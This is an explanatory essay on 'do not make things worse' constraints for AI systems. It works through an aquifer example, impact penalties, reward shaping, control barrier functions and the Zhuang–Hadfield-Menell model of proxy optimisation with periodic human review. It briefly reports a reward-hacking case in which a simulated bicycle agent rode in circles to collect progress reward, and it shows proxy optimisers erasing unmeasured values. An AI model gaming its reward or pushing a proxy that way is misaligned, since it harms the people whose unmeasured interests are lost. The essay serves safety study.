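# Constraints on the direction of change: telling an AI not to make things worse

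## What a constraint on direction is

A directional constraint is an instruction that specifies which changes an AI system may make to the world, but not what state the world should reach. Examples include "do not lower the water table" and "leave nobody poorer". AI safety researchers have mostly proposed such constraints as additions to a system's existing task.

Suppose an AI manages the aquifer under a town, the layer of rock and gravel that holds the town's water. The water level is 100 units when the AI takes over, and without the AI it would fall by 2 units a year. Under the AI it falls by 1 unit a year, so after five years it is 95 instead of 90. The level is 5 units worse than when the AI started, but 5 units better than it would have been without the AI. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the AI has made things worse, because they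 are comparing 95 with different numbers.

The town council could have avoided the quarrel by writing "keep the level at 100". That is a state specification, which describes the state the council wants. Its author has to know that 100 is the right level. If a run of wet winters lifts the water to 110, the AI must pump the surplus away, and a neighbouring town whose aquifer stands at 60 cannot use the rule without rewriting it. "Do not lower the level" works in both cases unchanged, and its author needs no opinion about where the water ought to be. The drawback is that the wording is incomplete.

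Anyone who writes a directional constraint has to choose a measure X that must not get worse, a baseline to compare it with, and a time horizon T. The constraint is then X(actual state at time T) ≥ X(baseline at time T).

The measure is harder to choose than it looks. The AI could have slowed the fall by halving the supply to every household, and a rule about the level alone would count that as a success. The council might instead list several quantities and require that none of them fall. European water law works roughly like this. It forbids the "deterioration" of rivers and lakes, and in its 2015 ruling on the river Weser, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a body of water deteriorates as soon as one of its quality elements drops by one class, even if the water body as a whole keeps its classification. If an element is already in the lowest class, any decline counts.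 The court therefore decided how finely to measure as well as what to measure, since a decline within one of the higher classes does not count as deterioration.

The baseline may be the past (100 here), a forecast of the present without the AI (90), or a forecast in which the AI skips only its latest action. People write "do not *systematically* worsen X" with the time span in mind. Aquifers drop in dry summers and recover in wet winters, so the AI would break the rule every July if the council checked weekly, but the level could sink for nine years before anyone objected if it checked once a decade. Tolerating small dips doesn't solve this, because a long run of dips, each too small for the gauge to detect, can empty the aquifer.

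### Agents, rewards and doing nothing

Technical proposals describe the AI as an agent that acts in steps. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard vocabulary. A state is a description of the agent's surroundings at one step, such as the water level, the weather and the position of every valve. An action is what the agent does at that step, and it leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or probabilities over several actions. A reward is a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. The agent aims for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The paper also assumes a "noop" action, doing nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

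In a toy environment, the programmer defines what doing nothing means. This is much less clear for the aquifer, where an AI that does nothing might stop the pumps, leave them running at their last setting, or hand them back to the engineer who ran them before. The forecast of 90 is based on something like the last of these. If the pumps had been stopped, the water might have risen, and then 95 would be a loss by this standard too. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, named this difficulty in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as an obstacle to using such comparisons outside toy environments.

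Doing nothing can also be harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot carrying a heavy box is hardly passive if it suddenly stops moving.

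### Limits and prices

A designer can impose a directional constraint as a hard constraint or as a penalty. Under a hard constraint, the agent looks for the most rewarding policy among those that do not lower X below the baseline, even if some other policy would earn far more reward. A penalty allows every policy but reduces the reward for some of them. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where d is the deviation of the actual state from the baseline state and β is a number that the designer picks.

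They prefer the penalty for general use and give two examples to explain why. In the first, a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both robots would do something irreversible by default, but only breaking the vase is a side effect, because the first robot could walk around it. A hard rule against ever making the starting state unreachable protects the vase but also forbids the omelette, no matter how much anyone wants it. With a well-chosen β, the penalty is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for finishing the omelette.

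The AI's behavior then depends on β, the size of the deduction. Suppose the aquifer AI gets 3 points for each unit of water it sells and loses 2 for each unit by which the level falls, and each unit sold lowers the level by one. Every sale nets a point, so the AI pumps the aquifer dry. If the deduction is raised to 4, every sale loses a point and the AI sells nothing. No fixed deduction gives it a reason to stop at 95, or at any other level the council might pick.

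Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this complaint about penalties throughout deep learning. A penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange between two quantities, not a level for either. They prove that in some problems the right coefficient does not exist. One of their examples is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted answer is 30 degrees. Minimizing cos x plus a fixed coefficient times sin x never gives that answer. Every coefficient below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and every coefficient above 1 gives 0, which respects the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Where a suitable coefficient does exist, finding it can take a lot of computation. To make half of a neural network's parameters zero, they had to train the network seven times with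 different coefficients.

Their other objection concerns accountability, which seems to matter more for a town council than the mathematics does. When someone relaxes a stated limit, others can see that the rule has changed. Lowering a coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. A developer who wants a language model to produce no unsafe answers may end up with one that produces a few in return for slightly more helpfulness, even though nobody decided to make that trade.

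The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Krakovna and colleagues agree that hard constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but break it on new data. So if seawater enters and ruins the aquifer when it drops below 80 units, the council has good reason to make 80 a hard limit. A penalty may be enough for ordinary rises and falls above that limit.

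"Do not worsen X" also differs from "improve X" in more than ambition. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, an AI that never acts satisfies "do not worsen X", because the result is the same as the baseline. The constraint gives the AI no reason to act and only restricts how it pursues some other task. Doing nothing does not satisfy an order to improve X, and the order has no stopping point unless its author adds one, so an AI told to raise the water level as far as possible would begin by cutting off the town's water.

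### Why ask for a direction

The practical case for such rules is that designers leave things out of the objectives they write. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective which mentions one aspect of the world implicitly gives every other aspect no value. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over whatever is in its way if that saves a moment. The designer could add penalties for damaging vases, electrical sockets and walls, but would never finish the list. They suggest the designer really meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

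Lindner and colleagues split the reward the same way, with one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the task is the reason for building the system, but the other part would have to cover everything that could go wrong. As a shortcut, they adopt an argument from earlier work by Rohin Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are more likely to hurt than to help. "Leave the rest alone" is therefore a crude first approximation to what people want, though it works better for a furnished house than for a town whose wells are already failing.

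In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described this research as a "minimalistic" form of value alignment, alignment being the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. She argued that human values are complicated and hard to write down in full, and that a general rule about what people do not want may be easier to capture. She also conceded that no useful measure of impact can be wholly neutral about values. If a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, whether it has done damage depends on whether anyone needed that particular water. The designer therefore still needs to know something about human preferences, though less than a full description of them would require.

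Karl Popper made a version of this argument about politics in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and reality in society*, which *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reproduces. Popper contrasted the Utopian engineer, who draws a blueprint of the ideal society and then builds towards it, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for and fights "the greatest and most urgent evils of society". He thought people could agree about evils far more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer can judge for themselves and others can hardly claim they would want to change places. He also argued that reforms of single institutions, such as health insurance or the courts, do limited damage when they fail, and a government can correct them. A blueprint for a whole society takes so long to carry out that ideals change along the way, and the steps already taken may then lead away from the new goal.

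Directional constraints depend on Popper's premise that people can often recognise a change for the worse without knowing what the best state would be. But Popper also wanted the piecemeal engineer to remove existing evils, whereas an AI told only not to make anything worse is allowed to leave them all in place.

In *We can work it out* (2024), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander objects that small improvements can lead to a dead end. He pictures possible societies as points in a landscape where height represents how well things go. A reformer who accepts only upward steps will climb the nearest hill and stop there, perhaps far below the highest peak. Reaching a higher peak may require going down first, and Alexander recommends tackling sets of connected problems together, as Roosevelt's New Deal did, even if some things get worse for a while. The objection applies more strongly to "never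 worsen X" than to Popper, because that rule forbids every descent. In the aquifer example, the result depends on the time span. If the town must draw the level down by 3 units to build works that will later add 20, a yearly check rules the project out, but a ten-year check allows it. Going down is worthwhile only if somebody knows that the higher ground is there, however, and Alexander himself cites Soviet central planning as evidence that planners of whole societies lack this knowledge.

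William MacAskill, also a philosopher, takes up the same dispute in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about where society should head as companies race to build AI far more capable than any human. He rejects utopianism, which means working out an ideal end-state and aiming at it, because earlier generations were confident in utopias that their descendants found appalling. The alternative is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill identifies this with Popper's piecemeal engineering and with "protopia". The futurist Kevin Kelly coined that word in 2011 for a future that gets one or two percent better each year, "more a direction than a destination". Kelly expects every solution to create new problems and looks only for a small net gain, so protopia is less strict than a rule that nothing may get worse.

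MacAskill sees much in favour of protopianism but does not think it can guide people through a period when many huge problems arrive at once. Solving problems one by one gives no way to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time for wisdom and coordination, and it may favour quick wins over the long run. Directional constraints have a similar weakness, because they rule out some options and leave the rest unranked. MacAskill instead proposes viatopia, a halfway condition from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers who know they should get to higher ground even though they do not know their destination. Viatopia is still a state to reach, so aiming for it still requires specifying a state, though an intermediate one. But several of the conditions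 on his provisional list concern keeping options open, and Kelly also advises against decreasing options. The range of open options is an attractive choice of X for anyone who does not know the destination, and Krakovna and colleagues base their penalty on a version of it, the set of states that the agent can still reach.

Proposals for AI systems fall into three families, and Amodei and colleagues sketched early versions of each in 2016. Impact penalties deduct reward in proportion to how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Conservative policies keep the agent close to a way of acting that people already trust, or require it to do at least as well. The third family uses Pareto improvement, a standard from economics under which a change is acceptable if it leaves at least one of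 the people affected better off and none worse off.

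## When rules about change add up to rules about states

"Do not lower the water level" mentions no particular level, but it still rules some levels out. Suppose the council compares each year's level with the year before and forbids any fall. Write X(t) for the level after t years. The change over T years is the sum of the yearly changes:

(X(1) − X(0)) + (X(2) − X(1)) + … + (X(T) − X(T−1)) = X(T) − X(0)

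In the sum of the yearly changes, each level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these levels cancel and leave X(T) − X(0). This is called a telescoping sum. If no yearly change is negative, the sum cannot be negative either, so X(T) ≥ X(0). A council that starts at 100 and forbids any yearly decrease has therefore forbidden every level below 100.

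The rule is stricter than a floor at 100, because the sum can start in any year. The level may never drop below the highest point it has reached so far. If wet winters lift it to 110, that becomes the new floor, and the AI may not use those ten units in the next drought. A fall to 104 would break the rule, even though it would satisfy "stay at or above 100". An AI rewarded for selling water would also have a reason to sell the surplus while the rain is still coming in, since it can never sell water that has raised the yearly reading.

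So this directional constraint is equivalent to a state specification whose floor is set by the starting state, at 100 for this town and 60 for its neighbour. The two are equivalent only because each comparison starts where the last one ended, which makes the terms cancel. If the baseline is instead a forecast of the level without the AI, the terms do not cancel, and the rule sets no fixed floor.

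### Rules that run in circles

The sum also works because the council judges every step by the same number. Suppose it instead scores the aquifer on three measures (water level, water purity and spring flow) and allows any step that raises at least two of them. A manager who wants most indicators to be up each quarter uses much the same rule.

The scores start at (1, 2, 3). The AI moves to (2, 3, 1), which raises the first two measures and lowers the third. It then moves to (3, 1, 2), raising the first and third and lowering the second, and then back to (1, 2, 3), raising the second and third and lowering the first. Every step passed, but the aquifer is back where it began. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle in elections, where one majority of voters can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

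Now suppose every step also wastes a little, leaving each measure 0.1 lower than it otherwise would be. The scores go from (1, 2, 3) to (1.9, 2.9, 0.9), then (2.8, 0.8, 1.8), then (0.7, 1.7, 2.7). At every step, two measures still rise by 0.9 while the third falls by 2.1. All three are 0.3 lower after one loop and 3 lower after ten, though the AI has never broken the rule.

If its actions are powerful enough, the AI doesn't have to go slowly. It can get from (1, 2, 3) to (0, 0, 0) in three permitted steps, by way of (2, 3, −2) and (3, −1, −1). It can move from any set of scores to any other in the same way, so the rule implies no lower limit on the scores.

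Mathematicians would say that these directions are not integrable. Directions are integrable, in the loose sense that matters here, if some single quantity rises whenever one follows them. "Uphill" passes this test, since the quantity is height, and a walker who only ever goes uphill cannot return to her starting point. "Clockwise around the lake" fails it. There is a clockwise direction at every point on the shore, but a walker who follows it faithfully arrives back where she started. For the two-of-three rule, the quantity would have to be higher at (2, 3, 1) than at (1, 2, 3), higher again at (3, 1, 2), and then higher at (1, 2, 3) than at (1, 2, 3), which is impossible. (Calculus uses the word more strictly, for directions that match the slope of some quantity exactly.)

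An AI cannot loop this way under a rule that lets no measure fall. The telescoping sum applies to each measure separately, so from (1, 2, 3) the AI can only reach states that score at least 1, 2 and 3, and it can return to the start only if no score ever changed. But the rule also forbids every trade-off between measures, including a step to (0.9, 10, 10), which most towns would take.

The council could instead add up the scores and forbid the total to fall. This would block the wasteful loop at its first step, which lowers the total from 6 to 5.7. But it would also permit (6, 0, 0), which still totals 6, and adding the scores requires deciding how much purity a unit of water level is worth. The two-of-three rule is attractive because it spares the council that decision, but it permits the loop.

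### Rewarding changes

Designers can also build a direction into an agent's reward function by rewarding the agent whenever some quantity improves. Researchers call this reward shaping. Designers usually use it to speed up learning, since an agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may explore aimlessly for a long time before it learns anything.

It can go wrong through the same kind of loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal.

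Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its task reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent scales down rewards for each step it has to wait. If γ were 1, the bonus would simply be the change in Φ, and riding away would cost exactly what riding closer had paid. With discounting, the bonuses still telescope. Over T steps they add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. As T grows the first term shrinks to nothing, which leaves −Φ(s_0). That amount depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Every policy gets the same constant, so the best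 policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it.

A bonus of this form may help an AI learn, but it gives the AI no reason to prefer a full aquifer to an empty one. Let Φ be the water level, starting at 100, and let γ be 0.9. An AI that holds the level at 100 forever receives 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 every year, for a discounted total of −100. An AI that drains the aquifer in the first year receives −100 at once and nothing afterwards, so its total is also −100. To protect the aquifer, the council would have to reward the level itself, or penalize falls without rewarding rises equally.

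Researchers understand fairly well how the bonus helps in simple cases. According to Bahrpeyma, Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that if a learner keeps a table of estimated values and picks actions by comparing values within a state, the bonus has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. The potential is then a first guess about which states are promising, which the learner can correct with experience.

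The theorem requires Φ to stay within fixed bounds and, in its original version, not to change during learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko relaxed the second requirement in 2012, but only if the designer uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. In a task that ends, every final state needs the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise Φ(s_T) remains in the sum, and the reward for changes becomes a reward for ending in a particular state.

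Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus on transitions that lacks this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which the bonus leads the agent to a policy that is not the best for the task. Designers who know more about the environment can use other bonuses safely. Bahrpeyma describes work by Forbes and colleagues on one such class, in which a main requirement is that later deductions cancel the whole bonus before the task ends.

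### Losing less as the room runs out

Engineers who build controllers for cars and robots often start with the states they know are unsafe and look for a rule about changes that keeps the system out of them. They describe the safe states with a function h, which is zero or positive in those states and negative elsewhere. If seawater ruins the town's aquifer when the level falls below 80 units, h could be the level minus 80.

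Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. He showed that, for a smooth h with a nonzero slope at the edge of the safe set, a system that starts safe stays safe exactly when h is not falling at any point where it equals zero. Later researchers wanted a condition that applied throughout the safe set, and several required that h never fall at all. Ames and colleagues call such conditions "overly strong and conservative" because they prevent h from dropping below any level it has reached, as in the example of the town that could not use its water above 110.

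Control barrier functions allow h to fall, but by less as the room runs out. In discrete steps, the usual rule is

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − a) h(t)

where a is a number above 0 and at most 1. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this form and notes that smaller values keep the system further from the edge. With a = 0.1, the rule permits a loss of 10 when h is 100, a loss of 1 when h is 10, and no loss when h is 0. An AI that uses its full allowance every time goes from 100 to 90, then 81, then 72.9. After fifty steps it still has about half a unit left.

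The number a therefore sets how much the rule resembles a floor. At a = 1, the rule reduces to h(t+1) ≥ 0, and the AI may use up all the room in one step. As a approaches 0, the rule approaches a ban on any fall in X. For the aquifer with a = 0.1, a level of 100 leaves 20 units of room, so the AI may lower the water by 2 units in a year. At a level of 85, it may lower the water by only 0.5 units. If wet winters bring the level to 110, the AI may take 3 units the next year and 2.7 the year after, so the town can use the extra water.

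Ames and colleagues' version of the condition also applies outside the safe set, where it requires the system to move back towards safety. If a sudden leak left the level at 70, h would be −10, and the next value would have to be at least −9. The researchers consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the safe set.

They also show that a similar result holds in reverse when the safe set is closed and bounded, and h is smooth with a nonzero slope at the edge. If some controller can keep such a system inside the set, then h satisfies a barrier condition of this kind, though the allowance may be more complicated than a fixed fraction. For these systems, an engineer loses nothing by replacing a floor on states with a limit on the rate of loss, but still has to know where the edge is. A council that doesn't know at what level seawater enters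 cannot write h, though it can write "do not lower the level".

A floor is worth expressing as a rule about changes because the rule can be checked one state at a time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that verifying a floor directly means reasoning about every path the system could take. With a valid h, the controller only has to check its next action against the present state. A safety filter can then let the task controller propose any action and substitute the nearest one that meets the condition.

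Finding a valid h is the hard part, because at every safe state at least one available action has to satisfy the rule. Wang and colleagues model a car on a race track, with five variables for its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. Distance to the edge of the track is not a valid h, because a fast car near the edge can't stop or turn in time. The region of safe positions they compute shrinks inwards as speed increases. The aquifer has a similar problem if a dry year removes 3 units whatever the AI does. At a level of 85 the rule permits a loss of only half a unit, so no action complies, and "the level minus 80" is not a valid h. Wang and colleagues report that there is no universal method for constructing a control barrier function, though several methods work for particular kinds of system.

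### Local peaks

Alexander's reformer gets stuck on a hilltop, which mathematicians call a local maximum. Whether it is worth leaving depends partly on how much time is left.

Shavit and Moses (2019), in *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions*, give the example of a person who wants a better score from an algorithm, such as a credit rating, and can take a limited number of steps. The score has a low peak to the left and a higher one to the right, beyond a dip. The person should go left with two steps or fewer and right with three or more, even though the score falls on the way. Shavit and Moses prove that if one policy is best regardless of how many steps remain, it must be the greedy one, which always takes the largest immediate gain. For a policy that climbs the slope, this requires all local peaks to be equally high. A rule that the score may never fall would keep the person on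 the left no matter how many steps were available.

A barrier rule would allow the town to build the waterworks, which a yearly check against any fall rules out. With seawater at 80 and a = 0.1, the AI could lower the level from 100 to 98 in the first year and to 97 in the second, which is low enough for the project.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about justice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2008), a lecture that preceded his book of the same name, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished comparative questions, about which of two arrangements is more just, from "transcendental" ones, about what a perfectly just society would be. He thought that political philosophers, John Rawls above all, had concentrated on the transcendental questions and that the answers did little to settle the comparative ones. At the time, more than 40 million people in the United States had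 no medical insurance. Sen compared the country with one that had fixed this problem but kept all its others. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that sorts societies only into just and unjust puts both in the unjust group. The opponents of slavery in the eighteenth century did not need a plan for a perfect world. Sen argued that a person can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without identifying the best picture ever painted.

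In the later book he added that knowing Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and McKinley. A review in La Vie des idées replies that everyone knows how to measure a mountain, but people thinking about justice also have to work out which standard to use, such as liberty or collective happiness. That seems right, but the difficulty lies in choosing X. Someone who has settled on liberty as the standard can still compare two societies without describing the freest possible one.

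Sen's argument justifies one comparison at a time, so it doesn't show that a long series of improvements leads anywhere good. The philosopher Gerald Gaus took up this point in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He accepted that people could do without an ideal if pursuing justice were like climbing a single smooth slope, but he doubted that it is, because institutions affect one another.

*Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus, 2018), a reply to critics of the book, gives an example with four areas of economic life: public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. A society can leave each area to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible societies. In the present society, a bureaucracy provides public goods and the market handles everything else. A democratic socialist gives this society a justice score of 50, and gives 100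 to an ideal in which people vote on everything except private goods.

Putting public goods to a vote would make the society look more like the ideal, but if the market still sets incomes, the rich may dominate the vote, and justice falls to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes would take the society further from the ideal but raise its score to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma between approaching the ideal and increasing justice now "The Choice". He argues that it becomes practically certain to arise as a society has more institutions and more of them depend on one another.

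Gaus takes his formal model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who used it for genes. N is the number of parts and K is how many other parts each one interacts with. When K is 0, changing one part changes the total only a little, and the landscape is smooth. When every part interacts with every other, the scores of neighbouring states are unrelated. David Wiens observes in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017) that a picture of mountains, which he traces to Sen, has shaped this debate. Gaus replies that "peak" and "rugged" have exact definitions in Kauffman's model and that he could drop the mountain vocabulary without losing anything. He cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom as evidence that real institutions interact this strongly. They found that changing a single rule could produce very different outcomes.

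Gaus still did not recommend heading for the ideal, because people can estimate the justice of societies close to their own much better than that of distant ones. This makes the 100 the least reliable number in his example. "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes," he writes. A society that follows Sen may get stuck at 60, while one that pursues the ideal gives up ten points now for a peak that may not exist. A rule against making things worse settles The Choice in favour of the 60.

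The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster had proved a related result in 1956, in *The General Theory of Second Best*. An efficient economy has to meet certain conditions, such as prices that equal the full cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents the economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. An economy that satisfies more of the conditions is therefore not necessarily better than one that satisfies fewer.

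Suppose a single company sells the town its water. Buyers take Q units when the price is 10 − Q. Each unit costs 2 to pump and causes 3 in damage to neighbouring wells. The market fails two conditions, since the company has no competitors and nobody pays for the damage. The company makes the most profit by selling 4 units at a price of 6. The total benefit, which is the value to buyers minus the pumping costs and the damage, is then 12.

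If the council brings in competitors, the price drops to 2, sales rise to 8 and the benefit falls to 8. If it keeps the monopoly but charges it for the damage, sales shrink to 2.5 and the benefit falls to about 9.4. If it does both, sales come to 5 and the benefit is 12.5, the highest possible. The existing arrangement is a local peak, because either reform alone makes the town worse off, although both together make it better off. A rule that the total benefit may not fall would block the reforms if the council made them one at a time, but would allow them as a single package. If the council had told its AI to satisfy more of the conditions for efficiency and never fewer, the AI could have begun by bringing in competitors, which would have reduced the benefit by a third.

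## Directions that cover only part of what matters

In the water-market example, the council knew everything that contributed to the total benefit. Designers of AI systems rarely have such complete knowledge, so the direction they give usually covers only some of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyzes what happens when an AI keeps pushing in such a direction. Its model is still the clearest formal account of the problem, and other researchers were extending and disputing it in 2026.

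### The model

People care about L attributes of the world. A state s lists the value of each attribute, and the utility U(s) measures how good people find that state. Increasing any attribute raises U. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The human cannot describe all of U to the AI. Instead, the human names J attributes, fewer than L, and gives the AI a proxy utility that depends only on those and rises with each of them. The AI then changes the world gradually. A rate function f(t) lists how fast each attribute is rising or falling at time t, so it gives the direction of movement. The state at time t is the starting state plus all the movement so far:

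s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

The AI has to stay among the feasible states and eventually raise the proxy as high as possible within them. The model assumes nothing else about the AI's path.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective.

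Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). If it raises the two named attributes together and lowers the other two together, it passes through these states:

| State | Proxy | Utility | Diversity and well-being lost per extra unit of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 7 |
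| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | none left to lose |

The early trades raise the proxy a lot relative to what the system gives up. By the third row the system has undone all the good it did, and it then gives up the last 2 units of diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by about 0.14 units. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their own version with every possible pair of named attributes, utility ended below its starting level each time.

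### Where the pushing ends

If the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there (Theorem 1). If diversity, for example, were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

An attribute at its floor may be tolerable, though. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every utility level u, however low, the set of states that resources allow and that have a utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here, compact means that the set contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity, so going far enough in any direction leads to a state that resources don't allow or that is worse than u. The condition holds exactly when, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute,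 a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that the AI eventually brings utility down to u or below.

Suppose the proxy omits diversity. Because the collection is bounded, diversity has a lowest value within it, and the floor can lie below that value. Because the collection is also compact, some state in it has the highest proxy value. From that state the AI can still trade a little diversity for a little revenue, which gives it a higher proxy value than any state in the collection. An AI that maximizes the proxy must therefore leave the collection, and every feasible state outside it has a utility below u. Conversely, if the collection is not compact, some attribute can go to infinity while utility keeps returning to u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that an AI can maximize by following that path.

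The recommender example cannot show unlimited harm, because squaring makes negative values use up resources too. Diversity and well-being would stop at zero even if their floors were lower. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where the harm is unlimited. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If beauty cannot go below 0, happiness and utility both end at about 4.25. If the floor is −10 instead, happiness reaches about 4.32 and utility falls to about −5.7. The AI gives up ten more units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness, and a lower floor would reduce utility further.

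Neth uses the example against the theorem. With beauty's minimum at 0, an AI that starts at (3, 3) lowers utility from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts at (2, 2) raises it from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it does not predict whether people end up worse off than they began. He also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, even though optimizing a proxy can plainly do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

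Both objections seem right, and they narrow what the theorem establishes. Unlimited harm requires a utility function with no lower bound and an unmentioned attribute that can fall a very long way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimization, a fall without bound is plausibly the default. Neth's examples suggest that this depends on where the lower bounds are. Harm relative to the starting state is a much more ordinary risk and requires neither assumption.

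### Holding everything else still

One remedy is to require the AI to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, which applies a starting-state baseline to each of those attributes separately. If the proxy is U with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Forbidding the AI only from lowering them would protect people just as well in the model, because the model assumes that more of every attribute is better. It might not in a real town, where a rising water table eventually floods the cellars.

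The remedy can be safe but useless. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resources. If the designers name revenue and engagement, the AI can do nothing, because the remaining 2 units are already split between those two in the best way. If the designers name revenue and diversity instead, the AI can move those from (1, 7) to (5, 5), which raises utility to 18.

Someone also has to know which attributes to hold fixed. A list of attributes is easier to write than a utility function because it needs no weights, but the designers left out well-being because they could hardly measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Impact penalties are meant to avoid the need for a list by limiting how much the AI changes the world in general.

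### Naming a new direction at intervals

The other remedy is for the human to review the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because an AI that destroys a vast amount of diversity for a little revenue is still following its instructions, so a human who fears the worst should switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only as much as it must to raise the named ones.

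The human then has to decide which attributes to name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or roughly how much utility people gain from one more unit of resources spent on it. In the recommender example this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to name the first two.

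Suppose the human names the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities. By Theorem 3, every efficient gain in the proxy within some region around the current state is then also a gain in utility. The AI moves resources from uses that add less utility to uses that add more. The benefit grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of the distance, so the benefit is larger over a short enough distance. The proof requires smooth functions and a utility with no increasing returns.

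Proposition 4 turns this into a speed limit. If the AI moves more slowly than ε and the human reviews it every δ units of time, it can travel at most εδ between reviews. Improvement is guaranteed as long as everything within that distance lies inside the safe region. If the recommender moves one unit of distance a day along the path in the table, it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) after 6.4 days. Designers who review it after a week find a utility just under 20 and nearly equal sensitivities, so they switch it off. If they wait two weeks instead, utility falls to about 14.5.

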